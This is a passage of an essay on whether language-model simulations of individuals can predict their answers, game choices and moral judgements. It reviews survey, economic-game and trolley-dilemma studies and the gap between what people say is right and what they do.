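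If a few hundred people have already answered a question, a cheap statistical program can predict one more person's answer about as well as a frontier language model given that person's interview. The program can't be trained to predict answers to a question that nobody has answered. The prompted clones can attempt such a question, but this study doesn't quite show how well they would do, because the GSS has published results for decades and Opus 5.5 had probably learned something about how Americans answer its questions before it received any interviews.

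### Games for real money

The five games put participants' money at stake, and one game, which they did not know in advance, determined their bonus.

- In the dictator game, a participant divides $5 between herself and a stranger, who has no say.
- In the trust game, the first player has $3 and can send some of it to a second player. The amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. Participants played each role, and the researchers counted the roles as two games.
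- In the public goods game, four people with $4 each decide how much to put into a common pool. The researchers double the pool and split it equally among the four.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get $6 each, and two who defect get $4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $8 and the other player gets $2.

Park and colleagues scored the clones by putting every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging the distance between each prediction and the participant's real choice, so a lower score means more accurate predictions.

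| Predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.39 |
| The sample's average choice in each game | 0.28 |
| Demographic clone | 0.27 |
| Clone with the interview | 0.28 |
| Clone with survey answers | 0.29 |
| Clone with both | 0.29 |
| The participants, two weeks later | 0.21 |

Personal data did not improve the predictions, and the differences between the clones are small enough to be due to chance. The fine-tuned model had a lower error, 0.24, but achieved it by predicting nearly the same choices for everyone.

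Clones given a participant's interview and survey predicted who would be more generous slightly better than clones given demographic facts. Within each game, the average correlation between the clones' choices and the participants' was 0.11 with the interview and survey, and 0.04 with demographic facts. The participants' own choices correlated at 0.44 when they were retested, which leaves room for far better predictions.

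The researchers checked 200 transcripts and found none in which the person said how they would play. Opus 5.5 found grounds for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview can reveal people's values without revealing how they act on them when money or reputation is involved. Dividing money with a stranger is closer to moral conduct than most of the survey questions are, so the failure to predict play in the games matters more for moral prediction than the number of games might suggest.

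The games also produced what Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality, a tendency for clones to behave more rationally than people. It was the one distortion that personal data did not reduce. To measure it, Park's team worked out which choice would have earned each participant the most, given how the others actually played. In the public goods game, the most profitable choice is to contribute nothing, because each dollar in the pool returns only 50 cents to the contributor. In the trust game, it is to send everything, because the second players returned an average of 47% of the tripled amount, or about $1.41 for every dollar sent.

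The measure is how much closer the clones' average choice is to the most profitable choice than people's average choice is, averaged over the five games. Demographic clones scored 0.042 and combined clones 0.043. The participants' own second session, compared with their first, scored 0.013.

"Hyper-rationality" is a questionable name for this result, because most of it comes from one game. In the public goods game, the combined clones contributed 56% of their money to the common pool, while people contributed 74%. Averaged over five games, that difference accounts for about 0.036 of the 0.043. In the trust game, the clones sent 52% and people sent 68%, so the clones' choice was less profitable, but the measure excludes errors in that direction. With no personal data, Opus 5.5 chose to give half of its money in both games. The clones may have stayed close to an even split regardless of what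 they would earn from it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the interview and survey brought the clones' overall cooperation rate closer to people's. Demographic clones cooperated 98% of the time, combined clones 70% and people 64%. But the combined clones barely predicted which people would cooperate, with a correlation of only 0.04.

### Clones that are too alike and too consistent

The researchers also checked whether the clones as a group resembled the sample. Across eight measures of distortion, the combined clones closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between the demographic clones and real people. The table leaves out hyper-rationality.

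| Measure | People | Demographic clones | Clones with interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Distance between the distributions of answers, in answer steps | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Average strength of the correlation between two questions | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Share of variation along a single dimension | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
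| Average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

For moral prediction, the link with ideology may be the most important of these. Real people's opinions often don't fit their politics. GPT-4o's notes on one interview describe a Republican who strongly supports his party on immigration but also supports abortion rights and legal marijuana. A clone that relied on his party would probably get his view of abortion wrong unless he had mentioned it. The combined clones reduced this error, but their attitudes still matched their ideology much more closely than people's do.

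Any program that makes a single best guess for each person will show some of these distortions, because its guesses leave out the random variation in people's answers. The guesses therefore vary less and correlate more strongly from one question to another. This might explain the narrow range of the clones' answers, since predictions from the decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, had 0.85 times the spread of people's answers, about the same as the combined clones' 0.87. But correlations between questions were 1.45 times as strong as people's for the trees and 1.74 times as strong for the combined clones, so the language model seems to have added some false consistency of its own.

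The clones similarly exaggerated an effect on judgements of blame. In one experiment, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medications, either deliberately or by accident, and then chose from several tasks. Those who read that it was deliberate were more likely to choose a task about blame and punishment. Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in units of the typical spread within them, was 0.41 for the real participants, 2.52 for the demographic clones and 0.81 for the combined clones. The clones' responses therefore shifted in the right direction but were too uniform. A researcher who used the combined clones to plan this experiment would recruit about 25 people for each version of the story, but would need 94 to detect the effect in real people.

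## New situations, changed wording and changed minds

The interviews with 1,052 Americans covered many of the subjects that the clones later answered questions about, such as religion, work and politics. But people who consult a clone on a moral matter will often ask a question that the person has never been asked, or an old question after the facts have changed. A woman who opposes cameras in her street might accept them if the police promised to delete the footage after two days. If the clone's data show only that she opposes cameras, it has to predict whether that promise would change her mind.

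*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 54 people in the United States. The topics were universal health care, surveillance cameras and whether to allow taller apartment buildings in residential neighbourhoods. These questions concern policy rather than somebody's conduct, but people's answers, like many moral judgements, depend partly on how much they value fairness, privacy and safety.

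### Current beliefs and changed circumstances

Participants rated their support for each policy from 1 to 10, and rated from 1 to 5 how much various reasons mattered to them. They then gave new ratings for hypothetical situations, such as rents falling by 10 to 15% after a city allows more apartments. A chatbot also interviewed them about their reasons, with follow-up questions based on their answers. The researchers turned this material into 1,742 test items.

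In 356 of the items, the model had to infer a current belief. For example, one participant had told the chatbot that people will oppose a surveillance system they can't trust. The model had to predict whether this person thought more accurate and reliable technology would raise or lower support for cameras.

In the other 1,386 items, the circumstances changed and the model had to predict the person's new ratings. In one of these, the operators keep camera footage for only two days and look at it only after a problem. The participant rated their support at 8 out of 10, and rated privacy 4 out of 5 and freedom 1 out of 5 as reasons.

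Inferring a person's current belief is closer to reading comprehension than to prediction. A language model wrote the questions about current beliefs from the interview itself. Although the researchers hid the answer being inferred, people tend to repeat themselves, so the rest of the interview can reveal it. When the chatbot asked one participant how crime affected support for taller buildings, the participant pointed out that they had been talking about crime for the entire conversation.

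In the table, a prediction of a new rating counts as correct if it is within two points of the person's answer on the 10-point scale, or within one point on the 5-point scale. For example, if someone answers 8 on the 10-point scale, any prediction from 6 to 10 is correct.

| Predictor | Current beliefs | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 65.8% | 58.2% |
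| GPT-4o with background facts only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o with another participant's interview | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o with all the person's data on the topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Best system | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

A version of Qwen was best at predicting current beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, was best at predicting judgements in new situations. Relative to always guessing the most common answer, the best systems closed about 62% of the gap on current beliefs but only 38% on new situations.

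The retest figures come from only 13 people, so chance could explain the best system's shortfall on current beliefs. Its shortfall on new situations is too large to be due to chance.

The majority baseline for new situations is less trustworthy. Li and colleagues report that its average error was 2.54 points, after converting all answers to a 5-point scale. But even if the 58% of its predictions within one point were all off by a full point, and the rest by the maximum of four, the average error would be only about 2.25. Either one of the two figures is wrong or the researchers calculated it differently from the others, so the 38% is a rough estimate.

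The generous scoring rule also overstates the models' accuracy. Sonnet 4.5 matched the person's answer exactly on 27% of the new-situation items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on that measure, did so on 36%. Accuracy varied greatly between people. Under the generous rule, Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted 33% of one participant's new ratings and 91% of another's.

### What a person's own interview adds

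GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations rose from 39.8% to 63.1% when it received the person's data as well as background facts such as age and income. The 23-point rise is large partly because GPT-4o started below random guessing. Its final score was only about five points above the majority baseline, if that baseline is right. Even with personal data, five of the 15 systems beat the baseline by less than one point. The added data included the person's survey answers as well as the interview, so the rise can't be attributed to the interview alone.

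Still, a long, detailed interview about health care helped only when it was with the person whose judgements were being predicted. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a different participant's interview on the same topic, its accuracy on new situations fell to 39.3%, no better than with background facts alone.

The interview also has to be about the right topic. When GPT-4o was given the person's own interview on one of the other topics, it kept about a fifth of its gain on new situations and practically none of its gain on current beliefs. For example, knowing somebody's views on cameras did little to help the model predict their views on housing. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match a question to related remarks and do not learn how the person reasons in general.

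The researchers looked more closely at four participants and found that interviews on another topic helped GPT-4o predict some people's ratings more than others'. For one participant, it correctly predicted 84% of new ratings from these interviews, compared with 39% from background facts. For another, it predicted 30% correctly from either source. Some people may apply the same few principles to everything, which would make their judgements easier to predict on a topic the interviews didn't cover.

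Longer interviews improved the inference of current beliefs but not the prediction of new ratings. Qwen2.5-32B inferred 68.8% of current beliefs correctly with five exchanges from the interview and 77.2% with the full interview. Its accuracy on new situations fell from 61.8% to 59.0%, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 64.2% to 63.1%.

Most of the useful information seems to come early in an interview. In a test on 23 participants' views about cameras, Li and colleagues replaced everything after the first seven exchanges with questions and answers about the weather, and accuracy did not fall. When they removed only the first seven exchanges, accuracy dropped sharply. People often give their main reasons at the start and then elaborate on them.

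Automatically picking out relevant exchanges worked less well than taking the first five. On new situations, Qwen2.5-32B scored 51.9% with five exchanges chosen by a keyword search and 59.2% with five chosen by a search that compares meanings.

### Whether someone will change their answer

Li and colleagues tested separately whether the model correctly predicted if a rating would change and, where both the person's rating and the model's prediction had changed, whether both had moved in the same direction. On health care, GPT-4o was right about the direction 88.9% of the time but right about whether there would be a change only 49.4% of the time, about as often as a coin flip. The participants' retest scores were 96.7% for direction and 80.0% for whether there would be a change.

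The models' usual mistake was to predict that people's ratings wouldn't change. The main accuracy score only partly reflects this mistake, because it counts any prediction within two points as correct. If a woman's support rises from 6 to 8, for example, a prediction of 6 is still counted as correct. A program that always repeated the person's original rating might therefore score quite well. It would be a more informative baseline than the most common answer, but the paper's main results don't include it.

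The 49.4% is also among the worse results. GPT-4o did better on cameras, at 65.8%, and Llama 3.3 reached 68.1% on health care. The health-care percentages all fit a total of just 47 judgements, and even fewer for the direction of change, so the exact figures don't mean much. The general pattern is more reliable, because most of the systems were worse at predicting whether people would change their answers than at predicting the direction of the change.

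These changes of mind are also hypothetical. The participants said how saving $3,000 a year would affect their view of universal health care, but they did not actually receive the saving. Since they gave all their ratings in one questionnaire, some may have kept their answers the same to seem consistent.

### A change of one letter

A clone can also fail because the underlying model misunderstands a new situation. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues took 30 of the moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had closely matched people's average ratings, and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. In one scenario, where a person "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", they changed "shame" to "shave".

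The researchers recruited Americans online and randomly assigned each person to rate either the original scenarios or the new ones, from −4 for extremely unethical to 4 for extremely ethical. After exclusions, 374 people remained. Their average rating was −2.94 for the original beard scenario and 0.48 for the new version. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the two versions −3.90 and −3.82.

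The researchers told both people and models in the instructions that strange wordings were not errors. They tested four models, including Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The table shows how much each scenario's average rating changed, in either direction, and how closely each model's ratings correlated with people's.

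| Who rated | Average change | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Different people rated the two versions, so some of the 2.20 comes from chance differences between the groups. But with nearly 190 raters per version, such differences would typically be around 0.2 points, far too small to explain the gap between people and models.

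Centaur did barely better than the Llama model it was built from, so training on millions of human answers didn't make it respond to these changes as people do. Fine-tuning on other people's answers did help in the study of 1,052 Americans, but that model was tested on the same questions it had been trained on.

Schröder and colleagues argue that we should expect this because a language model learns from sequences of words. It should respond sensibly to text that resembles its training data, but not necessarily to a situation that resembles that data only in meaning. Experiments usually present people with something new, so a model that handles only familiar material is of little use as a substitute for participants.

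The results support a weaker version of this claim. The models did respond somewhat to meaning, since Llama's and Centaur's ratings moved more than half as far as people's did. Even GPT-4o-mini's rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59 when the victims of a series of traps changed from stray cats to rats, while people's average rose from −2.78 to 1.24. Familiar wording seems to have pulled the models' ratings towards the familiar verdict, but not all the way. All four models are old or built on a model from 2024, so current ones may well handle such sentences better.

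The experiment compares averages, so it can't show how any individual would respond to a change of wording. But ratings of the new versions were more spread out than ratings of the originals in 28 of the 30 scenarios. For instance, people agreed fairly well about someone who offers to help an elderly neighbour paint his house (a standard deviation of 1.09), but much less about someone who offers to help paint his dog (2.57). Some participants may have found the sentence about the dog confusing. Still, if unfamiliar situations generally divide people more, the average answer is a poor guide to an individual's judgement in the cases where a clone has the least information.

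### Moral questionnaires and dilemmas

Researchers at St Petersburg State University and two other Russian institutes measured individual moral attitudes more directly. They interviewed 645 people, who then completed questionnaires on personality, values, moral and social attitudes, and their relationship to material goods. Five language models used the interviews to predict each person's answers, which covered 38 traits and attitudes.

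According to CNews' *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ*, a Russian news report on the study, the models did best on traits that people show fairly openly when they talk about themselves, such as religiosity and extraversion. Ideas of fairness were among the hardest to predict, along with hidden anxiety and attitudes to pleasure. The report gives no scores, so these predictions could have been slightly less accurate than the others or no better than guessing. As in HugAgent, using more of the interview did not always help, and for some traits a shorter, more relevant selection worked better.

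The models also rated people more favourably than people had rated themselves. They overestimated kindness and honesty, and underestimated materialism and the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy. People may have presented themselves better to an interviewer than on a questionnaire, or the models may tend to rate everyone favourably.

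This kind of error matters more for moral predictions than for most others. Suppose a man would say it is fine to keep the extra change a shop gives him by mistake. A clone that overestimates his honesty will probably predict that he thinks he should return it. A developer could correct a uniform overestimate by lowering every prediction, but that wouldn't help the clone tell which people are less honest than others.

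In *To What Extent Can LLM Reproduce Human Decision-Making?*, Ohba and Ishikawa tested whether a language model can predict some of a person's moral answers from others. Using survey data from Japan and the United States, they gave the model various combinations of a person's background facts, answers to a standard questionnaire about moral values, and answers to dilemmas, including some about whom to sacrifice. The model then had to predict that person's remaining answers.

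Some combinations produced above-chance agreement, but Ohba and Ishikawa conclude in their abstract that it reflected "bias rather than prediction". A model that gives everyone the majority's answer can beat chance without using anyone's questionnaire.

### Values that have not yet conflicted

Knowing a person's moral values does little to predict her answers to dilemmas, partly because people can state and even act on two values for years without revealing which matters more to them. For example, a woman might condemn a colleague for lying about his expenses and praise a cousin for giving up a job to care for his father. If her sister then asks her to tell the sister's employer that she was ill on a day when she was actually at a job interview, those earlier judgements don't show whether the woman will put honesty or family first.

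If her judgements follow a weighted sum, like the one fitted to the kidney choices, let *h* be the weight she gives to honesty in this case and *l* the weight she gives to loyalty. Her past judgements show that both are above zero. She will think the lie acceptable if

*l* − *h* > 0

but nothing she has said settles whether it is. Weights of 1 and 2 fit her record as well as weights of 2 and 1, and they give opposite answers. A thousand more examples of her condemning selfish lies or praising devoted relatives wouldn't help, because none of them sets one value against the other. One question about a white lie for a friend might tell the developer more.

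Even a past conflict between two values only partly shows how a person would judge a new one. If someone once refused to give her brother a false alibi for a burglary, we know that honesty can outweigh loyalty for her when the lie is serious, but it might not for a lie about a day's sick leave. Retrieving past trade-offs, as the best system in the Reddit study did, is therefore useful only if the person has already faced a similar conflict at similar stakes.

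The same problem could explain why models are better at predicting the direction of a change than whether one will happen. Huxiu's *麻省理工：靠访谈让AI模拟真人，这条路能走多远？* (2026), a Chinese article about HugAgent, suggests that an interview shows which way a consideration pushes someone, but not how strong it has to be before they change their answer. If a man complains about the cost of universal health care, a saving of $3,000 a year will presumably make him more favourable to it, if it has any effect. Knowing that he cares about cost is enough to predict that direction, but predicting whether his view will change at all requires knowing how much he cares about cost compared with his other reasons for opposing the policy.

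One HugAgent participant sincerely held two principles that led to opposite predictions about cameras. In the discussion of housing, this person wanted as little government involvement as possible and feared that cheaper apartments would bring crime. The wish for less government was a reason to oppose giving the police more power through cameras, but the participant supported them, as the fear of crime would suggest. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence that values carry over from one topic to another, but a concern for safety predicts support for cameras only if we already know that this person puts safety first. The housing interview offered a clue, because the participant wanted to keep limits on building, which are also government rules. To use it, a model would have had to notice the conflict with the person's stated dislike of government.

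When the person's record doesn't settle a conflict, a clone can only fall back on how people in general would resolve it. A developer can reduce the problem by asking the person in advance about the most likely conflicts. But some people won't know what they think about lying for a sister until she asks them to, so no earlier interview could have contained the answer.

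## What people say is right and what they do

A clone might correctly predict that a woman will call it wrong to lie for her sister, but she might tell the lie anyway. Predicting what she says is therefore different from predicting what she does. Nearly all the clones described so far learned from people's answers and had to predict more answers. The main exception was in the study of 1,052 Americans, where clones had to predict how people played games for real money. Interviews and surveys did not make those predictions more accurate.

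Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose when they have to give something up. To value a wetland, an economist could ask residents how much they would pay to protect it, or look at how much more they pay for houses beside it. In the standard theory, someone who chooses A when she could have had B reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. The inference works only if her choices are consistent, so she shouldn't pick B tomorrow when A is still available. When stated and revealed preferences conflict, economists tend to trust the choice, because people give up nothing by answering a survey.

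People's actions don't always reveal their moral judgements. A man who says it is wrong to drive after three drinks, and then does it, shows that he wanted to get home by car more than he wanted to avoid doing wrong, but he may still believe it was wrong. He may feel guilty, hide it from his wife and condemn a friend who does the same. He may also have been insincere when he called it wrong, but his driving can't prove that. A clone that inferred his moral view from his driving would therefore probably get it wrong, and a clone that used his stated view to predict whether he would drive would also be wrong.

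### Five mice or one

Psychologists call sacrificing one person to save several in a trolley dilemma consequentialist, because the choice depends on the outcome, and refusing to do so deontological, because the refusal follows a rule. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether students' answers to such dilemmas predicted what they did when the victims were in the room.

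At Ghent University in Belgium, 208 students rated how morally appropriate it was to sacrifice the few in ten dilemmas. They also filled in questionnaires on empathy, psychopathy, enjoyment of thinking and how important being moral was to them. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time. Each saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter told them that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine did not actually shock any mice. Another 83 students rated the same dilemmas, then only read about the mice and said whether they would press the button.

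| | Read about the mice | Faced the mice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 83 | 192 |
| Chose to press the button | 66% | 84% |
| Chose to let the five mice be shocked | 34% | 16% |
| Odds ratio for approving of sacrifice in the ten dilemmas | 2.14 | 1.35 |

The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of pressing the button rise with each unit of approval, so a value of 1 means no link. Approval of sacrifice predicted what students said they would do with imaginary mice, but its link with what they did to the mice in the laboratory was so weak that it could be due to chance. None of the personality questionnaires, including the one on empathy for animals, predicted the real choice either.

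The answers did predict how students experienced the choice. Students who approved more of sacrifice pressed the button sooner, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable. A clone built from the ten answers might therefore have predicted a student's feelings about the decision better than the decision itself.

The experiment is a limited test of whether people do what they say. The two groups contained different students, and nobody asked the laboratory group beforehand what they would do with these particular mice, so the difference between 66% and 84% doesn't show that any one student said one thing and did another. The laboratory group also reported being 55% sure, on average, that the mice would not receive shocks, although only 12 students were certain of it and most felt very uncomfortable. Leaving out the sceptics did not change the results.

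The students' choices also varied little. Always guessing that a student would press the button would have been right 84% of the time, and only about 31 students did anything else. With so few exceptions, it would be hard to show that even a good measure of moral outlook predicted what students did.

### The argument over the mice

Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that the researchers needed to test directly whether answers predict imagined behaviour better than real behaviour. One link can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the two barely differ. Evans and Brandt tested the difference with the same data and found that it was not significant, but the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the sample was too small to settle the question, but still thought it somewhat more likely that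 answers predict imagined behaviour better.

Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, raised two other objections. In every dilemma, the students had rated both sacrificing the few and refusing to. When Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other, the result came close to predicting the real choice. Bostyn and Roets replied that the subtraction treats two unequal scales as interchangeable. Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley dilemmas are mainly useful for studying how people in general think, for example why most accept diverting a trolley but not pushing a man in front of it. If so, answers to these dilemmas may be of little use for building a clone, which needs questions that distinguish one person from another.

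Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended the dilemmas on different grounds, arguing that few people face such a choice but everyone judges those who do. A clone that predicts only stated judgements would still help predict whether someone will blame a general, a surgeon or a colleague.

### Electric shocks for human volunteers

Bostyn and a larger team later repeated the experiment with people as the victims. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024) reported on 438 participants, and the extended version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, covers 794 in two studies. Each participant first answered traditional dilemmas. About two weeks later, they met three people wired to a shock device and could either let two of them receive a painful shock or redirect it to the third. This time the shocks were real, though safe, and the three people were working with the researchers.

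In this experiment, the answers did predict the choices. The paper calls the link moderate, whereas Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, describes it as "only very modest". The experiment had four times as many participants as the mouse experiment, so it is better evidence that a person's stated views give some information about what she does. It also suggests that the mouse experiment missed a weak link, though the change from mice to people could also explain the difference.

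Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn writes that the first decision revealed nothing about the second, which sounds odd when two thirds of participants repeated it. Both can be true if one option was much more popular. If 79% of people choose to redirect the shock each time, and their two choices are unrelated, about two thirds will still choose the same option twice:

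0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67

Even a record of what a person did a few minutes earlier may therefore be no help to a clone that has no information about what happened in between. Participants acted for different reasons, so people who did the same thing the first time could easily act differently the second time. Some wanted the fewest people to suffer, and others refused to hurt anyone. Some thought pain is easier to bear in company, and a few preferred to leave the matter to fate.

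People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas can help predict what they do years later. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, invited back 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. He replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' $1 bonus payments, so that pulling a lever or doing nothing would destroy real money. Those who had always minimised deaths in the old dilemmas were more likely to minimise lost payments in the new ones. Those who had once let more people die by doing nothing were also more likely to let more payments be lost by doing nothing.

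These links are statistically detectable but would do little to improve predictions about an individual. In the scenarios with payments on both tracks, about 87% of participants always destroyed the smaller number of payments, so it would be hard to do better than predicting that choice for everyone. Only about 14 of the 301 participants ever did nothing and let the larger number be lost.

Dickinson also tested cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a tempting but wrong answer. People who scored high were less likely than others to be consistently utilitarian in the hypothetical dilemmas, but more likely to be when the payments were real. A clone that had learned how reflective people choose from hypothetical answers would have adjusted its predictions of their choices with real payments in the wrong direction.

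### Money and generosity

In the mouse experiment, where participants had nothing to gain, people facing a real choice were more willing to harm one animal for the sake of five than people facing a hypothetical one. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, set self-interest against another person's welfare. Participants could keep more money if they let somebody else receive painful electric shocks, and they were more willing to do this when the money and the pain were real than when both were imaginary.

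So a developer can't correct a clone simply by assuming that people behave worse than they say they would. In one experiment people were more selfish when the situation was real, and in the other they were more willing to do something unpleasant for the greater good. In a second study, the more detail FeldmanHall and colleagues gave about the hypothetical situation, the closer people's answers came to what others did in the real one. A developer who interviews someone to build a clone will therefore probably learn less about behaviour by asking "Would you hurt someone for money?" than by asking a question that gives the sum, the strength of the shock and what the participant will see.

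People also misjudge how generous they will be. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) compared people's predictions about themselves and their peers with what people actually did. In one study, Cornell University students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil at a campus charity sale. In another, participants predicted how much of a $5 payment they would give to charity.

| | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for peers | What people did |
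|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Gave from $5 | $2.44 | $1.83 | $1.53 |

The forecasts for peers were much more accurate. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, says people understand others in general better than they understand themselves. Epley and Dunning suggest that people consider how most others behave when they predict a peer's conduct, but not when they predict their own.

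A clone that relied on the students' own forecasts would have predicted their behaviour poorly. Those forecasts could have been right for at most 60% of the students, made up of the 43% who bought a daffodil, if all of them had forecast it, and the 17% who said they wouldn't. Guessing that nobody would buy one would have been right for 57%. A model that imitates a person who describes herself as generous may copy her flattering forecast along with her values. To predict what she will do, it should probably start from what people in her position usually do and depart from that only when her own past behaviour justifies it.

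### Defending the opposite answer

The discussion so far has assumed that people at least hold the views they state. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this assumption with a conjuring trick. They gave 160 people in Sweden a clipboard with 12 moral statements and asked them to mark how far they agreed with each. One statement, for example, was that governments should not be allowed to monitor everyone's email to fight crime. When a participant turned the page, glue on the back of the clipboard pulled away a slip carrying some of the statements. This revealed versions with the opposite meaning, so a participant who had opposed email surveillance now appeared to have supported it.

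The researchers then asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this failure to notice a changed answer choice blindness.

These people may still have had moral views. Some may have misread the altered sentence, trusted the mark on the page over their memory, or felt awkward about contradicting a researcher. Many moral answers are also stable. The 1,052 Americans gave very similar answers on abortion and sexual conduct when asked again after two weeks. But the trick worked on questions that were in the news at the time, so public debate had not made everyone's opinion firm enough for them to notice a reversal.

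The result complicates the evidence from Reddit, where comments explaining a verdict seemed more useful to a model than the verdict alone. People can produce an explanation on demand for an answer they never gave, so a clone's training data from an interview like this one would include articulate arguments for positions the person had rejected. A developer could catch some of these cases by asking again later, in different words and without showing the earlier answer.

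### Three explanations of the gap

Philosophers have long discussed weakness of will, in which a person judges that an act is wrong but does it anyway out of desire, fear or habit. Harming someone for money seems to be an example. If weakness of will is the explanation, the person's stated judgement and the record of what she did are both accurate. A clone should then predict that she will do it and that she will call it wrong both before and after.

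The explanation fits the mouse experiment less well, since pressing the button brought no reward. Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018) reports that Bostyn observed that students who pressed it often seemed apologetic afterwards. But people also apologise for harm they think is justified, as a nurse does before an injection.

The students may also have been answering different questions when they judged and when they acted. In the ten dilemmas, they judged whether it is appropriate to sacrifice a human life, while in the laboratory they had to do something to a mouse within 20 seconds. Even a small change in the question can matter. In *Discrepancies between judgment and choice of action in moral dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and Mancini (2013) gave 240 people 24 dilemmas and asked either whether an action was acceptable or whether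 they would do it. How close people were to the victim affected what they said they would do more than what they called acceptable. A father can, without contradiction, think it acceptable for a stranger to sacrifice one child for five and know that he would never sacrifice his own.

On this explanation, the person hasn't contradicted herself. The clone needs to be told which question to answer and given as many details of the situation as she would have, such as who the victim is and what has already happened. Unusual dilemmas pose another problem because they may prompt ways of thinking that people don't use for ordinary moral decisions, a possibility that Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) discuss in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*. If so, a person's answers about runaway trolleys might help predict her answers to similar dilemmas but little else.

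The person may also have had no settled view until she had to choose. Choice blindness suggests that people sometimes work out what they think by looking at what they appear to have said, and perhaps also at what they have done. The participants who changed their minds about whom to shock after seeing the first shocks were responding to a consideration that hadn't existed when they answered the dilemmas. A clone can't recover a view the person hasn't formed yet, so it should give a probability for each option, account for the effects of wording and order, and update once she has chosen, because she may go on to defend the choice.

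Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking people for their judgement before and after a real choice. If a person acted from weakness of will, she should still call the act wrong afterwards. If her earlier answer was to a different question, a fuller description should make that answer match what she does. If she formed her view by choosing, her judgement should shift towards the act afterwards, though it might also shift if she felt guilty and was looking for excuses. Bostyn and colleagues asked the students to explain their decisions but did not report ratings of whether pressing the button was right. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) describe an experiment that compared judgements, with quiz participants who could lose their winnings as the victims. People judged the real case differently from the hypothetical one, so a real situation can change the judgement as well as the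 act.

### What to train the clone on

Suppose Ruth has 20 chances to keep money that isn't hers, such as a refund paid twice or a loan a friend has forgotten. She says keeping it would be wrong in 18 cases and fine in two. But she keeps it in 12 cases, the two she calls fine and ten of the ones she calls wrong.

A developer trains one clone on what Ruth says is right and another on how she behaves, and each learns its training data perfectly. He then uses each clone to predict both her moral judgements and her behaviour. He is assuming that Ruth does only what she thinks is acceptable, and that she thinks everything she does is acceptable.

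| Predictor | Judgements correct | Acts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clone trained on what she says | 100% | 50% |
| Clone trained on what she does | 50% | 100% |
| Her most common response every time | 90% | 60% |

The clone trained on Ruth's statements predicts that she will keep the money twice and return it 18 times. It is right both times it predicts she will keep it, but only eight of the 18 times it predicts she will return it. The clone trained on her behaviour predicts that she will approve of keeping the money in 12 cases, but she disapproves in ten of them. If a person's judgements and acts conflict in a share *d* of situations, a perfect clone of one will be right about the other in 1 − *d* of them. For Ruth, *d* is 0.5, so each clone is right only half the time about what it wasn't trained on, which is worse than a program that always gives the more common answer.

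More data of the same kind wouldn't help either clone, but a few records of the other kind might. Suppose Ruth's ten lapses are exactly the cases where she thinks nobody will notice. A clone given her judgements and this one fact can predict both columns perfectly, because it treats her view of the act and her chance of being caught as separate influences. Such facts are hard to get in practice, because people rarely write down their lapses and will give the flattering forecast if an interviewer asks about them.

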